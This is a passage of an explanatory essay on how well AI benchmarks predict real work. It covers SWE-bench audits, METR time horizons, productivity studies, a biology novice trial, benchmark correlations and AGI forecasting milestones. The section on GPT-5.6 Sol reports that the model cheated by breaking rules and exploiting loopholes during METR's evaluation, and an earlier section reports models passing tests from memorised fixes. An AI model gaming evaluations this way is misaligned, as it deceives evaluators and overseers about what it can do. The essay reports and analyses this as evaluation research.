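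A program then marks the patch by running two sets of tests. The tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The tests in the second set already pass and should still pass afterwards, which guards against a patch that breaks something else. The model sees neither set, and its patch must pass every test in both.

Claude 2, the best model in 2023, solved 1.96% of the problems in SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI worked with software engineers to check 1,699 of them and published 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified. The best score on this set was 74.9% in the summer of 2025 and 80.9% six months later.

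### What the audits found

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the test. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

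In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests looks for a function called "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a good patch that uses another name fails. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for things the problem didn't mention. In one case, the original fix dealt with three issues, but the model received the description of only one.

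OpenAI found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500, but did not audit the full set. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, a solver who lacked it could score at most about 84%, and a model at 80.9% would have almost no room left to improve.

Some models already had knowledge of problems in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting called "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this setting. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the items. A model that had memorized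 the right function name could therefore pass a test that a more capable model failed because it chose a different name. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks.

On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation to use it. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Engineers counted 249 broken tasks, and a review led by AI agents counted 200.

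If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests could account for much of this. The engineers judged that in 9.4% of the benchmark, the main fault was tests that check too little, which lets incomplete fixes pass. Memory may account for some of the rest. OpenAI found signs of it in SWE-bench Pro too, though they were rarer and milder.

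### What maintainers would accept

Even a sound set of tests checks only whether the code works, but in a real project a person also decides whether to accept it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches written by people, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch.

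The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. All of those patches had previously been merged, so the 32% they rejected give an idea of how much such judgements vary. METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted only about 37% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Dividing this by the human rate, to allow for the maintainers' strictness, gives about 55%, so nearly half of the passing AI patches would still have failed review.

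Some rejected patches were wordy or ignored the project's standards, which shows that the tests cover too little of a programmer's job. Others broke different parts of the code. Some passed the tests without properly fixing the fault, which shows that some tests are too easy. Models with similar scores could also differ in code quality. GPT-5's code was noticeably worse than that of the Anthropic models.

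METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a pull request after comments, and better prompting might have removed many of the faults. METR did favour the models in one respect, by telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The fixes were also small, and the human versions changed about 17 lines on average. These results can't be combined into a trend with METR's earlier comparison on 18 tasks, in which its own staff reviewed one model's work on much larger changes, averaging over 500 lines.

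### Developers who thought they were faster

An AI-written patch saves a programmer time only if requesting, checking and correcting it takes less time than writing the patch by hand. METR tested this in a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers in early 2025. According to a blog post by Dubach, the researchers expected to measure how much AI would speed up the work. Developers using AI took 19% longer but believed they had been 20% faster.

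The result surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR thinks the maintainers' later verdicts make the result slightly less surprising. The trial also counts against a common alternative to benchmarks, asking users whether a tool helps them, because these users were wrong about the direction of the effect.

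Other developers have gained from AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three experiments in which companies gave a random subset of 4,867 developers a tool that suggests code as they type. Those with the tool completed 26% more tasks, though the true figure could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained most, which may be one reason why METR's experienced developers did so much worse. METR also measured a different outcome, the time a task took, while the companies counted finished tasks.

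### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measure tries to express a model's score in terms of human work. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* and METR's own pages describe the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of software tasks, and METR uses the times of those who succeed to give each task a length.
2. Each model attempts each task, usually about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
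4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve is logistic, which means that it has the form

P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^k]

where t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the formula gives one half. A model with a twelve-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person twelve hours. The figure doesn't mean that the model works for twelve hours, or that it can replace a person for that long.

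METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also defines an 80% horizon, read off the same curve. If h is twelve hours and k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, 90% of the time on 80-minute tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. If k is 0.5, the 50% horizon is still twelve hours, but the 80% horizon falls to 45 minutes. Two models can therefore have the same 50% horizon and differ greatly in reliability. Someone who can check an answer in a minute might be content with a 50% success rate, but someone who would have to redo the work to check it needs a much higher rate.

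The long tasks are the weakest part of the measure. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR warns that its current tasks can't give reliable readings above 16 hours. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, argues that the steady growth in horizons comes almost automatically from fitting a logistic curve. That seems too strong, since the curve would show no growth if a new model didn't solve longer tasks than its predecessor. But the post is right that solving one more long task can make a large difference when there are so few of them.

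In June 2026, the test result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on a scoring rule. METR (2026) detected more cheating by the model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes this cheating as breaking the rules or taking advantage of loopholes. R&D World reports the three values METR obtained.

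| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |

The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

The usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for a forecast of useful work, because a customer who asks for a working program doesn't want one that only passes the checks. But the rule may understate what the model could do. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, a model that cheats isn't trying to do the task as set, so its failure is weak evidence of whether it could have done it. Leaving those attempts out doesn't solve the problem either, since they included several of the longest tasks, where METR had the least data.

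### Pull requests at one company

Company records avoid the artificial conditions of a test but have their own problems. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

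Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a 46% gain. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. Two methods that compare each new user only with people who hadn't yet started gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

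The evidence here mostly suggests that people did not respond to the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, despite what Goodhart's law would predict. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the additional pull requests were more often new features and fixes than routine maintenance.

The number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI tools took over much of the reviewing. A merged pull request was therefore weaker evidence in 2026 than in 2024 that a colleague had found the code acceptable, even though the company counted merged pull requests the same way in both years.

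The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality didn't fall sharply. That measure wouldn't detect code that works but is hard to maintain. The company also paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied later stages of software development, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows estimated output after adopting successive tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work alone, relative to output without these tools. A commit is a recorded change to the code, and a release is a packaged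 version for users.

| Measure | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A forecaster would report a gain of 180% by counting commits but 30% by counting releases. Counting releases may understate the gain if each release now contains more. Counting lines of code almost certainly overstates it, because AI tools can write verbose code.

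Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that each stage needs both the output of the stage before and some human effort, such as review, and that one can't easily replace the other. Their estimate of how easily, called the elasticity of substitution, is 0.25. If the two inputs have equal weight, a single stage then produces

Y = [½U⁻³ + ½H⁻³]^(−1/3)

where U is the output of the previous stage and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Raising U to 2.8 while H stays the same raises Y by only 24%. An unlimited supply of U would raise it by 26%. Once code is plentiful, then, a model that writes still more of it adds almost nothing until people can review and release faster.

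Demirer and colleagues studied the last stage, use, by tracking apps on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose overall, and sharply on two of the four, but total use of apps in their first three months didn't increase on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for themselves or sell to other companies, where much of the benefit could lie.

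### Novices in a laboratory

Test scores are further removed from outcomes in biology than in software, because a model can answer questions about laboratory work but someone else has to do it. By 2025 leading models outperformed experts on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology. People worried that such models could help untrained users acquire dangerous skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that concern with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

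The participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%).

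This result does not prove that AI made no difference. So few people finished that the ratio between the two rates, 0.79, has a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completion.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The task people completed most often was growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the low completion rates, the team devised a combined analysis of all the tasks, which estimated a roughly 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

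Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. They clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but the ratio they predicted between the two groups, 2.25, is within the trial's interval.

The participants' experience suggests some reasons why high test scores didn't carry over. Experts write the benchmark questions in precise terms, while a novice has to work out what to ask and then recognise a bad answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to show than to describe. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. In a task that required analysing DNA sequences, however, the models often gave wrong answers, which better questions might not have fixed.

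### Invalid tests, slow adoption and old models

A test score can fail to predict results in real work because the test is invalid, because something prevents people from using the model's abilities, or because the results come from models that developers have since replaced. These explanations lead to different forecasts, since a better test would fix the first problem, new habits and procedures would fix the second, and a newer model would fix the third.

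METR's patch review is the best evidence of a fault in the test. Maintainers judged the same patches that had passed the tests, so overworked reviewers or untrained users can't explain the gap between test scores and maintainers' approval. The models' age can't explain it either, because both results are for the same older models. The gap could still be smaller for newer models. METR found some sign that approval was rising more slowly than test scores, which would widen the gap, but that sign disappeared when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time.

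Obstacles to adoption better explain the difference between commits and releases. A model may be able to write code, as the tests indicate, but a forecast of finished software can still fail because people have to review, package and choose that software. MIT Sloan's account of the research by Demirer and colleagues emphasizes whether AI can also ease those later stages. If it can, output could rise quickly even if models get no better at writing code.

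METR's trial dates from early 2025 and the laboratory trial from that summer, so neither gives a good estimate of what current models can do. But newer coding tools can raise real output without closing the gap between commits and releases. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by about 40% and releases by 10%. With agents added, the increases were 180% and 30%.

At the company He and colleagues studied, output rose as developers gained experience with AI, but better models came out during the same months. When the researchers tested for an effect of each new model, an invented release date in August 2025 seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Their data therefore can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of wider use. Repeating METR's patch review with a 2026 model would be more informative, because the maintainers could apply the same standard as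 before and changes at a company wouldn't affect the result.

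## Whether different tests measure the same capability

Researchers can compare coding benchmarks with records of real work, but most named tests have no such records. It is easier to compare tests with one another. If models that do well on one test also do well on many others, passing one is evidence that a model would do well on the rest, and the forecaster's choice of test matters less. If not, a pass is evidence of little more than the model's ability on that test.

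### Four models and three tests

Suppose four models have these invented scores.

| Model | Released | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20% | 15% | 40% |
| B | 2023 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| C | 2025 | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| D | 2025 | 65% | 75% | 85% |

Researchers often compare two tests with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order in which each test puts the models. For n models it is

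ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. A value of 1 means that both tests give the same order, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other. Mathematics and coding differ only on whether C or D is better, so their correlation is 0.8. Coding and law also have a correlation of 0.8, and mathematics and law have one of 0.6.

Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for such correlations. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between models. For the ranks in this table, that sum, called the first component, captures 82% of the variation and might be interpreted as general capability.

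But both 2025 models beat both 2023 models on every test, which accounts for most of the agreement between tests. Within each year, the model that was better at mathematics was worse at law. If we subtract each year's average rank from its models' ranks, the correlation between mathematics and law falls from 0.6 to −1. Somebody who chose between C and D by their mathematics scores would pick the one that is worse at law.

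### One large factor

Scores on real benchmarks correlate about as strongly as scores on the invented ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The wide spread of release dates inflates these figures too. Epoch AI notes that its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order.

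Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed language models' benchmark scores the way psychologists analyse people's test scores. Nineteen models had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component captured 90% of the variation in scores, compared with a typical 40% to 60% when people take psychological tests. To remove the trend over time, he then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by date and analysed only how far each model fell above or below it. The first component still captured 77%, and all ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks stayed positive. Release date therefore explains part of the agreement between these benchmarks, but far from all of it.

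The sample is small, but *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) similarly found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

Krakauer also thinks the common factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among models released in the year ending in March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The last figure comes from only four models. Three components always account for all the variation among four models, so the first would have captured at least a third of it even if the scores had been random.

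A large factor shows that test scores are correlated, but the correlations alone don't show why. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together, and proposed that a single general ability was responsible. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small, unrelated abilities, because any two tests would share some of those abilities.

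### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that one number per model is enough to predict its score on every benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 ÷ [1 + e^(−α(C − D))]

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores change with capability around that point. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

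| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. This lets it compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests. Old models have scores on easy tests, new models have scores on hard tests, and some models in between have taken both kinds.

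Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, with index values for 264 models. Epoch uses each model's best score across its settings and leaves out models with fewer than four scores. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so an index value is meaningful only relative to other models' values.

The highest ECI has risen fairly smoothly, which is good evidence that developers have kept improving their models on many benchmarks at once, including ones that earlier models could hardly attempt. The rise doesn't show that every capability has improved at that rate, because fast gains on some tests can hide slow gains on others. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these can't be used to compare long-term progress in the two fields, because the method scales both to rise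 at the same overall pace as the general index.

The shape of the rise depends on the choice of scale as well. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a measure needs equal intervals before anyone can speak of its rate of change, and that measures of AI capability lack them. The formula above illustrates the problem. Define a new quantity

c = 2^(C/5)

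which doubles with every five ECI points. It puts the models in the same order, and with the formula rewritten to suit, it predicts exactly the same score on every benchmark. But a straight line in C is exponential growth in c, and the benchmark scores can't tell us which of the two is capability. Epoch AI itself noted that when the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A chart of one would therefore show steady progress while a chart of the other showed exponential growth.

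A single number also can't summarize the scores when the test-takers include people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles like ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. No single index can put people above those models on one test and below them on the other. The common factor therefore describes the language models that companies have built so far, and it might not fit a system built very differently.

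### Reasoning tests and knowledge tests

If benchmarks have discriminant validity, scores on two reasoning tests should correlate more with each other than with scores on a knowledge test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what the makers said each one measured, then set aside four on which the models hardly differed and four on which problems with answer formats had distorted the rankings.

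Among the capability benchmarks, rankings often agreed as well across groups as within them. Only summarisation was distinct from the other groups. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers also tried to predict held-out answers to individual questions, using either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark. They measured accuracy as the chance that the prediction rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate scores raised this chance by an average of 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Separating reasoning from knowledge therefore brought no extra improvement.

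The method can detect when tests measure different capabilities. Some safety benchmarks check that a model refuses harmful requests, and others check that it doesn't refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, and separate scores raised the chance by 0.062.

Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from how they are scored. Desai and colleagues estimated the effects of score format and concept together, and found that sharing a score format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. Rankings were especially similar among benchmarks in which a language model marks free-form answers. A benchmark can also measure something other than its stated subject. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is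 that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy rankings agree more closely with those of reasoning benchmarks than with those of other bias benchmarks.

These results don't show that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing. As the researchers acknowledge, they didn't remove the large common factor before comparing the groups, and it could hide smaller differences. Krakauer did remove the common factor from his five benchmarks. Afterwards, competition mathematics and graduate science scores were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school mathematics and coding scores (0.53). Most of the other pairs became negatively correlated, largely because subtracting what five tests share roughly equally makes the average correlation between the remainders about −0.25. His average was −0.24. The two positive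 pairs are better evidence of narrower abilities, though they rest on 19 models.

A pass on a test called "reasoning" may be about as good evidence of knowledge as of reasoning, and test names are often unreliable. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from research published between 2018 and 2024. They found that 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) gave any evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure, 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark of something similar, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. These figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately.

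A weak correlation between two reasoning benchmarks is hard to interpret without a definition of reasoning. One of the benchmarks may be faulty, or their designers may have meant different things by "reasoning".

### Two answers about economic benchmarks

Several newer benchmarks imitate paid work, and companies may consult them when choosing a model. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) investigated whether these benchmarks measure anything that ordinary ones miss. It used the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026, which covered twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a single model at a single setting. Four of the benchmarks were economic, covering professional tasks, command-line work and simulated customer service. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

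Zhu wrote down his hypotheses and thresholds before he began. In his structural test, he checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a separate factor. He counted a factor only if it explained more variation than the matching factor in 95% of random data sets of the same shape. Only one factor met this threshold, both before and after he adjusted for release date, so he found no separate economic factor.

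His predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from other information.

| Information used | Variation in the hidden scores explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors drawn from the other eleven | 81% |

Three factors predicted slightly better than one average. The 95% interval for the improvement excludes zero, so the average leaves out some predictive information. That information is not specifically economic, because the three factors also gave better predictions for seven of the eight other benchmarks. The three factors predicted better than the average with linear methods, which fitted best, but worse with methods based on decision trees.

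The structural test is much less sensitive than the predictive test, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. With 96 configurations, a second factor had to reach a strength of 1.57 to count, but the strongest candidate reached only 0.91. A difference too weak to form a factor can still improve a prediction slightly. The structural result therefore shows only that any separate economic ability was too weak to detect in this sample.

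Release timing and scale alone explained 46%, which makes the 77% less impressive. The eleven predictors also included the other three economic benchmarks, which made the hidden scores easier to predict. Those hidden scores were also test scores, so Zhu's result doesn't show whether a system that passes a coding test can write a patch that maintainers would accept.

### Shared causes

The common factor could come from a general ability that improves everything a model does, or from companies working on everything at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls these the "deep" and "contingent" explanations. If the contingent one is right, improving a model's coding and improving its mathematics take unrelated work, and developers do both because customers want both. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

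In the post's analysis, a second, much weaker component provides some evidence for the contingent explanation. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks, but comparatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. Most are versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, which had concentrated on coding agents. If a single ability determined performance on every test, that focus should have made the models exceptional at mathematics too. However, the component was only borderline statistically significant.

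Shared training data would also produce correlations between tests. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of web text, and a better collection can raise scores on many tests. Larger models also tend to do better on nearly every test. Zhu reports that the average correlation on an earlier leaderboard fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Ryan Kearns removed the effect of scale in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Zhu's own adjustment for release date lowered the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models the true change could be anything from a small rise to a fall of 33 points.

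The common factor remains after each of these adjustments, and each probably overcorrects. Later models are more capable, so subtracting the effect of release date also subtracts some of the capability that researchers want to measure.

How much the cause of the correlation matters depends on the forecast. A forecaster predicting how next year's leading models will do across many tests can rely on the correlation even if the contingent explanation is right, as long as developers keep working on everything. But to infer a general capability from one system's pass, a forecaster needs to know that the system was built like the others.

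### A model trained for one test

Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.7. Among ordinary models, one that scores two standard deviations above average on the first test should score about 1.4 standard deviations above average on the second. Now suppose a developer takes an average model and raises its score on the first test by two standard deviations through practice on that test alone. The same calculation would give a score 1.4 standard deviations above average on the second test, but the model's score there will still be average.

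Models can rank differently on two tests of the same capability because they have had unequal practice at the tasks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared model rankings on two tests of mathematical word problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings differed at first but agreed much more after each model had received some training on the task. Some of the original disagreement therefore came from differences in familiarity with the task rather than in mathematical ability.

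A developer can also make a specialised system look general by reporting scores from different variants on different tests. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, cite an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If the best score on each test comes from a different variant, no single model achieved all the published scores. Because those scores are all high, they also make the common factor across tests look stronger.

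These studies rarely include systems built for one test that can do nothing else. Epoch AI, for example, requires four benchmark scores, which would have excluded Deep Blue. The correlations therefore come from systems general enough to attempt many tests, so they can't show that a future system that passes one test will be general.

For ordinary models, the common factor is still useful because an average of other benchmarks predicts a hidden score fairly well. An average is also harder to inflate than a single score. If the developer in the example practises on one test out of twelve, the average rises by only about 0.17 standard deviations.

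A forecaster can check a suspicious pass against the model's other scores. If those scores put its ECI at 140, its expected score on ARC-AGI is 25%. A score of 85% would suggest that its developers had prepared for that test in particular or that the model had found a shortcut. This check works only for tests whose scores follow the common factor, and win rates against human judges in a Turing test apparently don't.

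## How the choice of milestone changes a forecast

The dates forecasters give depend heavily on the kind of milestone they choose. Instead of a named test, they can choose a broad description of ability, such as doing every task better than people do; a piece of real work, such as writing a novel that wins prizes; or an economic outcome, such as a fall in the share of adults who work.

| Milestone | How easily people can settle it | How it could occur without the capability | When it tends to arrive |
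|---|---|---|---|
| Named test | Easily, if the terms fix the set-up | Leaked answers, or practice on similar items | Early |
| Broad description | With difficulty, usually by asking experts | Generous referees | Late |
| Completed real-world task | Fairly easily, once somebody attempts it | Luck, human help, or one success in many attempts | Early or late, depending on the task |
| Economic outcome | Easily, from published statistics | A recession, a fraud or a change in the law | Usually last, because people have to adopt the technology |

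### The same forecasters on different milestones

In spring 2026, the expert panel LEAP forecast when AI would reach a test-based milestone and a broadly described one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, on METR's measure. The median year for AGI was 2050. The panel's description of AGI is far more demanding because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation.

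LEAP will settle the AGI question by asking whether most of its members agree that AGI exists. This avoids testing a system in hundreds of occupations, but the members could agree years after a system first fits the description, or before one does. The 2050 date is also conditional on their agreeing before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Including the 20% chance that they don't moves the date by which agreement has a 50% chance to the late 2050s. An earlier tournament by the same institute asked instead whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

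Forecasts of more loosely described milestones are even harder to settle. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* has to work out what Anthropic means by "powerful AI" before it can restate the company's prediction as a falsifiable claim.

Economic outcomes need no such interpretation, but they may lag well behind the capability. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago asked economists about capability and economic outcomes separately. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports that the economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI completes years of research in days and acts as independently as a chief executive. Even in that scenario, they expected America's labour force participation rate to fall from 61.9% at the time of the survey to 59.3% in 2030. Output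 might respond sooner. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, says growth in the fastest scenarios could reach levels last seen around the Second World War. A forecaster who chose employment as the milestone could therefore give the same event a later date than one who chose growth.

Economic figures also have many causes. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* records a bet between two forum users, Remmelt and Marcus (not the AI critic Gary Marcus). They defined a crash as meeting two of three criteria based on three prominent AI companies. Marcus put his chance of losing at about 4%, mostly because one of the companies might collapse through fraud or internal turmoil.

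### One survey and two dates

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others about "full automation of labour", which is reached when machines could be built to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year by which researchers as a group saw a 50% chance of each.

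| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The latest figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. AI Impacts collected the survey answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. It invited 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 replies. The survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found researchers to invite. The 2138 date comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation 122 years away.

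The forecasts put full automation later than high-level machine intelligence. Taken literally, that order is impossible, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. A change of wording still moves the date by 56 years, which is more than the 19 years that the date for machine intelligence moved forward after eight years of progress in AI.

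One explanation is that the word "automation" made researchers think about adoption, which laws, unions and customers could delay for decades. But the labour question includes an instruction to consider only whether full automation is feasible, so this explanation holds only if many researchers ignored it.

The preceding questions may also have affected the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) explains that before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They were then asked to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case will probably give a later date than someone who has read only the phrase "every task".

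A survey by Anthropic gives this account some support. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own job by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and just over half. People may be more cautious about a job they know in detail. They may also be right that making one brilliant discovery is easier for a machine than doing a whole job reliably, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone was mistaken.

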